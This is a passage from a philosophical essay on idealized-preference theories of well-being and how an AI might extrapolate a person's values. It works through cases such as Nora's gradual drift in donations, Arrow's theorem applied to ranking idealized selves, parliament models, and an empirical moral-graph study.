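Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the informed self against Rosati. He reads her as objecting that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, which leaves no room for ideals that conflict with those motivations. He answers that the ideals are motivations too. If the tactless woman wishes she were gentler, the AI informs that wish along with her other motivations, and her informed self can say what kind of person she should be. He adds that full information would change her motivations for the better.

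The first part of the reply is right about what goes into the procedure, but that doesn't guarantee anything about the result. Tom's wish to be the kind of man who takes the lifeboat out in any weather is one of his motivations, but it is gone after ninety mornings of films about drowning. When the AI asks the informed Tom what kind of man to be, he leaves out courage, and nothing in his answer shows that he used to want it.

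The Tom of three months ago would say the change isn't beneficial, because he knew about the danger and wanted to be brave anyway, but the informed Tom may be relieved. On a full-information account the informed Tom is right by definition, but Rosati was questioning that definition, so Beaulieu needs another reason to call the change beneficial. He has one for the doctor who kept the truth from dying patients, because her own earlier standards supported her change of mind. His reply therefore works for cases where information corrects an ideal, but not for cases like Tom's, where it only weakens one.

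*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle, 1999) explains why it is hard to say which changes to a person are improvements. We can correct beliefs without begging the question, because a correct belief is a true one, but character traits have no such standard. If Noggle became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might leave philosophy for business school. To call either set of traits ideal, we would already need to know what makes his life go well.

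Noggle's solution is to base a person's good on the central concerns that make them who they are, rather than on more peripheral ones. His character Cathy doesn't want a cat, but only because she wrongly believes she is allergic, and correcting this belief changes nothing central to her. If courage is central to Tom, an AI could treat it as fixed and let information revise the rest. Being central is a better reason to apply a wish first than being a wish about other wishes. But this approach would also protect any bad ideal that was central enough, as Himmler's hardness may well have been.

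### Carlsmith's objections

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) asks what happens if people's own attitudes determine the extrapolation procedure. His character Harriet wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. Extrapolation usually gives priority to the second wish. Carlsmith objects, as Watson did to Frankfurt, that both are just desires. The same objection applies to wishes about procedures. For example, Harriet might want an AI to make her consistent, but consistency might require her to give up several things she loves, and it isn't obvious why her desire for consistency should outweigh all of them.

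A partial answer is that Harriet's desire to see her co-worker fail implies no opinion on how to work out what she wants, while her wish to be rid of that desire does. This makes the wish relevant to choosing a procedure, but not decisive. A club can have a committee write its rules and still let the members object to what those rules would do.

People may also have no settled wish about procedures, since most have never thought about them. Carlsmith suspects that their choice might depend on the weather, their breakfast or the order in which they had read some books. The AI could ask which of these possible choices represents them best, but their answer might depend on the same accidents. If they are torn between two procedures, telling them to decide by using the best one doesn't help, just as it doesn't help to tell a group that disagrees about voting methods to vote on the question by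 the best method.

His next objection is that present wishes could never count as mistaken. Suppose Helen approves of a procedure that removes any affection she can't justify, and then learns that it would remove her affection for her nephew. She could reasonably decide that the procedure is flawed. But if her first answer is binding, she can't take it back, even though she is allowed to be wrong about everything else. Others might make worse choices, such as agreeing to look at any pattern of whirling pixels that the AI displayed, or choosing a procedure that locked in their beliefs before they had learned much.

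Saying that they wouldn't choose this if they were wiser relies on an idealized self to choose how to idealize, and the AI would first need to know how to produce that self. One could look for a procedure that the resulting self approves of, but Carlsmith replies that this approval is too easy to achieve. Someone who can brainwash a man into caring only about paperclips can probably also brainwash him into believing that the treatment made him wiser. The test might therefore fail to distinguish the honest official from the crook.

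Adding more checks doesn't resolve the difficulty. Carlsmith considers defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He can't see why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a further set of copies to check the checkers. An AI that is only looking for a good procedure can stop adding checks when they aren't worth the effort. A definition of what is good for Carlsmith also has to limit the checking, but whatever the limit, he can describe a more careful procedure that might give a different answer.

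Carlsmith thinks the actual person must sometimes just choose. A friend of his was upset that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith's reassuring answer is that the friend is free to reject such a self. But Oskar is equally free to reject the self who has read the letters, and Carlsmith's answer doesn't distinguish the two refusals.

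### A hundred small steps

A compromise is to change the imagined person a little at a time and let each version decide whether to accept the next. Later versions can revise the person's present wishes, so those wishes are not treated as infallible. The process is also less circular, because every approval comes from a self who has not yet undergone the change. A man who cares about his family would refuse a single-step change that made him care only about paperclips.

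But the steps can add up. Suppose Nora gives £1,000 a month to a hospital. She wouldn't mind becoming someone who gives 2% less, since £20 hardly matters, but she would hate to become someone who gives less than half of what she gives now. After each change, she has the same attitudes about her new amount. After n steps, she gives £1,000 × 0.98ⁿ a month.

| Steps taken | Monthly gift | Does the previous Nora accept it? | Does the first Nora accept it? |
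|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £980 | Yes | Yes |
| 34 | £503 | Yes | Yes |
| 35 | £493 | Yes | No |
| 100 | £133 | Yes | No |

Nobody deceived Nora, and each version judged the next one correctly by her own standards, but the first Nora would still be appalled by the last. Smaller steps wouldn't help, because steps of 1% would lead to the same result in about twice as many steps. Real approvals would also include some mistakes. If each approval had an independent 1% chance of letting through a change that the person would have refused after proper thought, the chance of a hundred approvals without a mistake would be only 37%.

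Whoever chooses the steps also has a lot of control over the result. Nora might be just as willing to become someone who gives 2% more. A hundred such steps would take her to about £7,245 a month, if she could afford it. Her approval rules out sudden changes, but it doesn't determine the direction of gradual ones.

One remedy is to tell each Nora where accepting the next step will eventually lead. Suppose the AI offers at most 100 steps, and each Nora refuses to continue if the final gift would be less than half of her own. The Nora who has taken 65 steps gives £269 and stops, because the remaining steps would lead to £133. The Nora who has taken 30 steps gives £545. She can predict that going on would lead to £269, which is slightly less than half, so she stops too. The first Nora can then safely accept the first step, knowing that she will end up giving £545.

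This protects the first Nora from anything she would find unacceptable, but her stopping point is rather arbitrary. If the AI had been willing to offer 105 steps, she would have refused the first one by the same reasoning and stayed at £1,000.

Foresight can also prevent good changes. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to the America of 1800. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was gone, but he thinks interracial marriage would have disgusted most of them, and they might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. Someone whose views would change this much in small steps might therefore refuse the first step if he knew about the last. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he leaves open whether an AI would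 need one.

It might help to show the first self the reasons for each step as well as the result. Nora would see "it's only 2%" a hundred times, and could say at once that this doesn't justify giving up most of what she gives. The abolitionist would see that he got to know people he had been taught to look down on and found he had been wrong about them. He might still refuse, but he would have to explain why these discoveries didn't matter. The first self's objection counts for more if it still objects after seeing the reasons, so the AI has to give it some information before asking whether it vetoes the result.

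### Endorsement in current AI documents

Some recent writers on AI use endorsement to judge how a system may change people, and it matters a great deal whose endorsement counts. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so developers should try to control how those wants develop. In their view, a system should aim to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet certain constraints.

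One constraint is reflective endorsement, which limits how much the person would, at the end of the period, prefer some readily available alternative to what actually happened. This is measured by D(τ; θ_T), where τ is everything that happens over the period and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, and it has to stay below a chosen limit. Kanwal and Tran wait until the end because people often regret what they wanted at the time, or come to value something that felt like a burden.

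The last Nora would pass this test, because she gives £133, thinks it about right, and has no complaint about how she got there. A successfully brainwashed person would also satisfy this particular constraint. Kanwal and Tran say they chose the final moment for simplicity, and that one could instead require endorsement over a longer period. A period that included the first Nora would reveal the problem, but the same approach would also count the earlier views of the slave owner whom a truthful novel turned into an abolitionist.

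A second constraint does more to protect Nora. It limits how far her preferences can differ from what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal interference by the AI, or a human tutor when the purpose is education. The difference must stay below a fixed limit at every moment, and the sum of the differences over the whole period must stay within a separate limit.

Kanwal and Tran describe the first of these limits as a limit on speed, but their formula limits the size of the gap. If Nora would have gone on giving £1,000 without the AI, and the limit is £20, the formula allows the first step. It forbids the second, which is no faster, because the gap would grow to £39.60. A true speed limit would allow all hundred steps unless the total budget stopped them. The formula is therefore safer than the limit they describe, at least against slow drift.

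The result then depends on the baseline. If Nora would have drifted down to £133 without any help, an AI that helped her get there would not have moved her away from the baseline. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate when someone's existing course includes addiction or discrimination. Another of their constraints forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, but Nora could take all her steps without believing anything false.

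The companies that build AI systems use simpler standards. Under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, people's reliance on the model is acceptable when they would endorse it on reflection. The standard is what the present user would endorse after thinking about the matter, without necessarily having been changed by years of using the model. A man who lets Claude write his business letters might endorse that reliance, while a student who wants to learn to write might not.

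OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, stays closer to the person's actual wishes. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that its models should serve what people value, within boundaries that the company sets, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. A person's request therefore counts when they make it, but "ordinarily" allows for exceptions such as Fred, who asks for box A when the diamond he wants is in box B.

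Suppose Nora asks an assistant every month to reduce her payment to the hospital by 2%. Her instruction is clear, and an assistant that treats it as the best evidence of what she values will make the change. An assistant that goes by what she would endorse on reflection has to decide what she would be reflecting on. She would probably approve of this month's cut of £20 or less, but she might be shocked by the whole series of payments since the first £1,000. The assistant could find out by showing her the list.

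## Rules that set no fixed order among the conditions

The honest official may lose his ideal if knowledge always comes first, and Huck may hand Jim over if the person's own wishes always come first. One response is to combine the conditions without a fixed order, as a committee can reach a decision without ranking its members.

### A circular ranking

Suppose an AI has imagined three versions of Anna and has to choose one to speak for her. Anna A knows the most about her brother but has hardly thought about what she knows. Anna B has thought for the longest. Anna C is the closest to the loyal sister that the actual Anna wants to be. The full rankings are:

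| Condition | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A | B | C |
| Reasoning | B | C | A |
| Closeness to the self-ideal | C | A | B |

A natural rule is to compare the Annas in pairs and prefer whichever does better on most conditions. A beats B on knowledge and closeness to the ideal, B beats C on knowledge and reasoning, and C beats A on reasoning and closeness to the ideal. Whichever Anna the AI chooses, another is better on two of the three conditions. The AI could compare two of them and then compare the winner with the third, but the Anna left out of the first comparison would always win, so the result would depend on the order of the comparisons instead of the order of the conditions.

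Giving each Anna points for her place in each ranking doesn't help much. With two points for a first place and one for a second, every Anna gets three points. If we then add Anna D, who is slightly worse than A on every condition, she comes just below A in each ranking. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, A gets six points, C five, B four and D three. Adding D makes A the winner, even though nobody would choose D. Since the AI decides which selves to imagine, it could change the winner by imagining another poor candidate.

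### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this sort. He was studying how a society could combine its citizens' rankings into a single one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that the same mathematics applies to choosing between scientific theories, with criteria such as accuracy and simplicity in place of citizens. Ranking selves by conditions has the same form.

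Suppose a rule takes in each condition's ranking of at least three selves and produces one overall ranking, with no gaps or circles. Arrow's requirements then become:

- The rule works whatever the rankings are.
- If one self is better than another on every condition, it is better overall.
- The overall ranking of two selves depends only on how the conditions rank those two.
- No condition is a dictator, meaning one whose preference for one self over another always prevails.

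Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. Majority comparison fails because it can produce a circular ranking, and points scoring fails because D affects whether A or C ranks higher.

Lexical priority, in which a lower condition counts only where the higher ones leave a tie, meets every requirement except the last. If knowledge comes first, knowledge is a dictator. Okasha considers a rule like this for science, with fit to the data at the top, and finds two problems. Someone still has to rank all the other criteria, and real data contain errors, so a theory that fits them slightly better may only be fitting the errors. An AI's model of Anna would contain errors too. It might wrongly estimate that A knows slightly more than B, and lexical priority would then pick A however badly A did on the other conditions.

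Okasha notes that similar impossibility results apply even if the AI only has to pick one Anna instead of ranking them all, as long as its picks from different sets of candidates have to be reasonably consistent with one another.

### Whether the escapes from science apply here

Okasha thinks the most promising escape from Arrow's result is to use scores instead of rankings, as Amartya Sen proposed for societies. A ranking can show that A knows more than B, but not by how much. Scores can show this, though they avoid Arrow's result only if one can compare them across criteria in some way. Okasha's example is Bayesian reasoning, which judges a theory by multiplying how probable it was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence. If each criterion's scores have their own units but also a natural zero, and none is negative, comparing percentages is enough, such as 10% less scope against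 15% more accuracy.

Suppose the AI can score the three Annas.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Closeness to the ideal | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 108 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 |

There is no longer a circle, but A wins if the AI adds the scores and C wins if it multiplies them. The winner by addition also depends on the units. If the AI measured knowledge in units twice as large, the knowledge scores would halve, and C would then have the highest sum. The ranking by product would stay the same, because all three products would halve.

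Probably nobody could supply such scores. One could count the facts each Anna knows, but then knowing the number of hairs on her brother's head would count as much as knowing whether he is ill. Years of thought have a unit and a natural zero, but Helen's long reflection on her lodger shows that more years are not always better. Even with good scores, one would still have to choose between adding and multiplying them. Okasha finds the same in science, where escaping Arrow's theorem leads back to a problem that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had already described, in which many rules are acceptable and nothing singles out one of them. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga doubts that the escape works even for science.

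Another escape is to drop the requirement that the rule work for every possible set of rankings. Michael Morreau argued against Okasha that Kuhn's criteria can rank rival theories in only a few ways, so the requirement is often out of place. Whether one theory is simpler than another doesn't vary as a voter's tastes do. Okasha replied to Morreau and Stegenga in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) describes a continuing debate over whether the comparison with voting is apt at all.

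Something like Morreau's point holds for knowledge. If one Anna knows everything another knows and more, no sensible ranking by knowledge could put her lower. But closeness to the ideal depends on whose ideal it is, so an AI that serves many people would face many different rankings. Restricting the rankings also helps only if it rules out the circles. It would do so if the selves lay along a line, such as Anna after one, ten and a hundred years of education, and each condition had a best point on that line with a steady decline on either side. The middle self would then never be the worst on any condition, but A, B and C are each the worst on one, so they can't be lined up this way.

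The number of votes can also change. Okasha suggests splitting an ambiguous criterion such as simplicity, since one theory can have simpler mathematics than another but take as much work to use. Splitting knowledge into plain facts and vivid appreciation in the same way would give it two votes out of four.

### Weighing wishes about wishes

In a 2019 research agenda, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed constructing a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, from the many partial and conflicting preferences a person already has. Preferences about other preferences also get weight, and can increase or decrease the weight of those others, but they don't automatically override them. Because the result is a numerical score, it can't rank outcomes in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

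Giving such wishes limited weight could save Jim. Suppose Huck's pity for Jim has a strength of 10 and his sense of duty to Miss Watson a strength of 8. If his wish to be less soft-hearted lowers his pity by 1, pity is still stronger, at 9 to 8. If it lowers his pity by 3, duty is stronger, at 8 to 7. A rule that always granted such wishes would remove the pity altogether.

But suppose Fred's hatred of Steve also has a strength of 10, and his reluctance to kill has a strength of 8. Fred's wish to lose his hatred must subtract more than 2 to save Steve, whereas Huck's wish must subtract less than 2 to save Jim. If the two wishes are equally strong, no setting saves both men. Fred's wish may be stronger, since Yudkowsky stipulated that it would grow over the years, but Huck's conscience torments him, and more thinking might strengthen it too. A rule that uses only strengths can't distinguish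 good ideals from bad ones.

Weighting also requires someone to put pity, duty and hatred on the same scale, which again raises the problem of comparable scores. But it has an advantage over lexical priority, because a small error about one wish usually changes the totals only slightly.

### A parliament of possible selves

In 1994, Sobel raised four objections to theories that rely on a fully informed adviser. One is that a person's outlook changes with age, so the informed version of Anna at twenty may disagree with the informed version at sixty, and it isn't clear which should prevail.

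Two of the other objections concern how an adviser could compare lives. Sobel argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life as a monk, with the outlook of someone who has also been a gambler and a general, may be nothing like having been a monk. The process might also drive the adviser mad.

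Finally, the adviser might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Someone who suffers severe brain damage might judge their new life mainly by how much they have lost, though that life could still be worth living. An adviser used to near-perfection might judge an ordinary life the same way.

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who posted as lukeprog and crazy88, propose a parliament, an idea they adapted from Nick Bostrom. They imagine simulating many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing along different paths. Some of these versions join the parliament, where they vote on choices and trade votes. They may reach a decision that none of them fully agrees with.

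The parliament lets Anna at twenty and Anna at sixty settle their differences without anyone having to live several lives and forget them. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that it is less clear how the parliament deals with members who think the actual Anna would be better off dead. No member can compare all the lives, because each has lived only one. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this might be acceptable in an AI's method, though it might not be in a definition of what is good for someone. They also warn that if most paths lead to madness, choosing members at random might produce a "vote by the mad".

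It isn't obvious why a vote should settle a conflict within one person. Voting among citizens is fair partly because they all have to live with the result. The imagined Annas don't, unless the simulations are detailed enough to be people, which would be a good reason not to run them. So it makes little sense to give each Anna a vote out of fairness.

Votes might instead serve as evidence. If many people separately estimate the weight of an ox, their errors tend to cancel out. But versions of Huck who all grew up in the same town would share many of its errors, and adding more versions would only make the majority look more convincing. Votes can also be evidence only if there is something for the members to be right or wrong about. Muehlhauser and Williamson can say that this is what the actual person values, and they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they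 knew how such a parliament had voted. This modest claim is probably true, but a person can learn from a vote without being bound by it.

Trading at least lets members express how much they care. A version of Anna who cares intensely about her brother could give up her vote on where to live in exchange for support on the savings. But the outcome depends on which deals the rules allow, and three members with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B could still cycle through the options without settling if they dropped each deal when somebody offered a better one. Whoever chooses the paths also decides how many seats each outlook gets.

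### Acting only where the orders agree

A more cautious rule runs the extrapolation in every order and acts only on what all the results have in common. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, gives some mathematical support for this. He asks what is morally better when idealized advisers disagree, and he allows for pairs of options where neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a rule must handle any rankings, treat all advisers alike, respect their unanimous preferences and judge each pair of options separately. Adler finds that with more than two options, only the Unanimity Rule qualifies, which ranks one option at least as high as another only if every adviser does. Majority voting becomes possible if the advisers can disagree in fewer ways, but adding a consistency requirement and another mild requirement rules it out again.

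Each order of extrapolation can take the place of an adviser. The honest official can learn what the bribes would buy, learn what harm they do, and move toward his ideal in six different orders. With the numbers used earlier, he refuses the original bribe in all six. The AI can therefore conclude that he would want to refuse, even though two of the orders destroy his ideal. This is a success because the AI doesn't have to decide which order is right.

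If somebody then offers a bribe 50% larger, the two officials who lost their ideal accept it and the other four refuse. A parliament with one seat for each order would refuse by four votes to two, while the agreement rule would give no answer, though the builder still needs one. The AI could leave the decision to the actual official. That may be sensible, but it gives priority to his present wishes whenever the imagined officials disagree, which is exactly when the order matters.

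The more orders the AI tries, the less likely they are to all lead to the same conclusion. A single strange order could block a conclusion that all the others supported. The AI could ignore a few exceptions, but it would then need a cut-off for how many. Agreement among the orders also doesn't prove that a conclusion is good. If Huck's principles rest only on the idea that property is property, every order might end with him returning Jim to Miss Watson.

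### Trying a second order

The rule that lets an AI try a second order of evaluation comes from Yudkowsky's answer to a reader who asked how CEV would force people's volitions to agree. He replied that it wouldn't, and that humanity might not want anything coherent. The AI would first extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to fit together without vetoes from more distant selves. It would try the second order only if that failed, and it should report failure if both did.

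Yudkowsky would let the AI search only for coherence, not for results that somebody likes. It should search a small number of possibilities and accept an adequate result instead of looking for the most coherent one. It must not create agreement where none exists, and a Last Judge should check that the answer makes sense.

The limits matter because each additional order tried is another chance for a false success. Suppose a person wants nothing coherent on some question, but each order has an independent 10% chance of producing an answer that looks coherent by accident. Trying two orders gives a 19% chance of at least one false success, and trying sixteen gives about 81%. When a design fails, Yudkowsky would similarly allow programmers at least three tries but thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen.

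He was writing about agreement between people, but an AI could apply the same rule to one person whose wishes contradict each other. It would help someone who gives muddled answers in one order and clear ones in another. It would not help the official who knows only what the bribes would buy. That official clearly accepts in one order and clearly refuses in the other. Since the AI tries a second order only when the first gives an answer that makes no sense, it would stop after whichever order it tried first. The AI could discover the conflict by always running both orders, but it would then need a rule for when they disagree.

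### Easier to forbid than to command

Another approach builds on Yudkowsky's idea that a future self's distance should weaken its instructions to act more than its warnings. He added that a warning needs less agreement, and can come from more distant selves, when it rules out a narrower range of futures. In Anna's case, a distant self who tells her to bury copper wire under the garden would need a much better case than one who tells her not to throw away a particular old letter, because keeping the letter on bad advice would only take up a little space in a drawer.

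This works best when a veto leaves plenty of alternatives. If Anna can only pay her brother, give to the hospital or keep the money, a self who vetoes two of these has chosen the third. With only two options, vetoing one means choosing the other. Suppose a third of the official's imagined selves is enough to veto something. When the larger bribe arrives, the four who want to refuse can veto accepting it, and the two who want to accept can veto refusing it. He has to do one or the other, but the rule permits neither.

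Vetoes also tend to protect whatever already exists, which is why Yudkowsky demoted the rules about influence soon after writing them. He worried that they would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' original procedure with a better one, since a group that can act only by compromise will find it almost impossible to agree to stop compromising. An individual can have the same problem. If Oskar's distant selves could easily veto anything that disturbed his marriage, he might never find out whether he wanted the truth.

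### Asking which value is wiser

All these rules need an AI that can simulate people in great detail. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people about their values instead. They object that CEV treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI must guess by simulation, and they prefer a record of values that anyone can inspect.

Five hundred Americans, representative in age, sex and politics, took part. Each participant chose one of three requests that ChatGPT might receive: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or somebody asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If participants offered slogans, the chatbot asked what they had paid attention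 to when making similar choices. It summarized the result on a "values card", and 97% of participants produced one.

GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which someone moved from one participant's value to another's, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. One value is wiser than another in a given situation if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it makes clear what really mattered or balances the other with something else that matters. Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow between two values when most participants saw a gain in wisdom, and they call the resulting network a moral graph. They used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values in the graph. In this ranking, being judged wiser than a highly ranked value counts for more.

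The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small circle. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the arrows in the circle and say their method cannot resolve circles, which might require voting or separate models for different people. Women who had considered having an abortion most often expressed the value "informed autonomy", which rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes.

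Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89% of participants agreed that their own value's position was fair when they saw it beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the same figure for people who endorsed the value judged wiser over their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can accept the position as fair without endorsing the value ranked above theirs.

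The lack of circles is encouraging, but the method may have helped produce it. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants might have approved of some changes in the opposite direction if it had told those stories equally well. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have biased the results and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Participants were also about as likely to pick values from a different request as values from their own, at roughly 38% each. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalize, but some of the cards may have been vague enough to fit anything.

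The method was designed for groups, but its question about wisdom would also suit one person with conflicting ideals. Ruth could say that loyalty is wiser when a friend is in trouble and impartiality is wiser when she decides who works in the bakery. Or she might find a third value that covers both, such as repaying friends only with what is hers to give. She doesn't have to decide how much impartiality a given amount of loyalty is worth. But the method relies on the judgment of actual people, and most people in Huck's town might have agreed that a boy who overcame his sympathy for Jim had become wiser.

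Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence could add new values and arrows for people to check. This might let a person follow moral reasoning they couldn't have done alone. But it could repeat what happened to Nora, since a person might approve every arrow in a long chain and still reject its last value if asked to compare it with the first. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for following a chain one step beyond the values people had directly compared, and say that longer chains need more research.

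The same three researchers also contributed to a broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). It argues that AI systems and institutions need a structured account of what a value is and when one value improves on another. A better value might correct an error or omission, or explain how to handle a conflict. For example, respect for the person you are talking to can explain when honesty should come before tact. The paper also argues that theories based on idealized preferences don't themselves determine what counts as "full information", so someone has to supply a view about what matters. That is a fair criticism of the informational condition, but the paper's own account also needs such a view to decide what counts as an omission. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical.

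### What can stay unsettled

Carlsmith suggests that some indeterminacy may be tolerable. Some people are bald, although nobody can say exactly how much hair a person must lose to count as bald. Similarly, different procedures may produce different idealized selves who still agree about a great deal. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his idealized selves would spend their lives eating bricks or making as much helium as possible, so it would be a mistake for him to do either, even if those selves never agreed on what he should do instead.

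A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that waiting for one's idealized selves to agree is always safe only for people who don't yet know what they value. Such people benefit from waiting if their idealized selves eventually agree, and they lose nothing if those selves never do, because every outcome is then equally good. But someone already devoted to a cause could lose a lot by giving it up for whatever an arbitrary procedure happened to produce.

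Carlsmith would still consult imagined versions of himself, but as advisers. He describes a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see everything his actions affect, but is no cleverer than he is. He trusts it a good deal, and would probably listen if it told him not to do something. If the ghost built a civilization of other ghosts and they gradually became incomprehensible, he would trust them less, and at some point there might be no fact about whether they had gone wrong. He would then have to decide how much their opinion counted. He thinks choices like this partly create a person's values, and that people have to keep making them, even before they have all the information.

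This fits Ruth's situation well, because there may be no answer for an AI to discover even when she is fully informed. In choosing whether to keep Joan or the better baker, she also chooses whether to become someone who puts friends first. An AI that can't consult her could keep both bakers on until she returns, if the bakery can pay them for that long.
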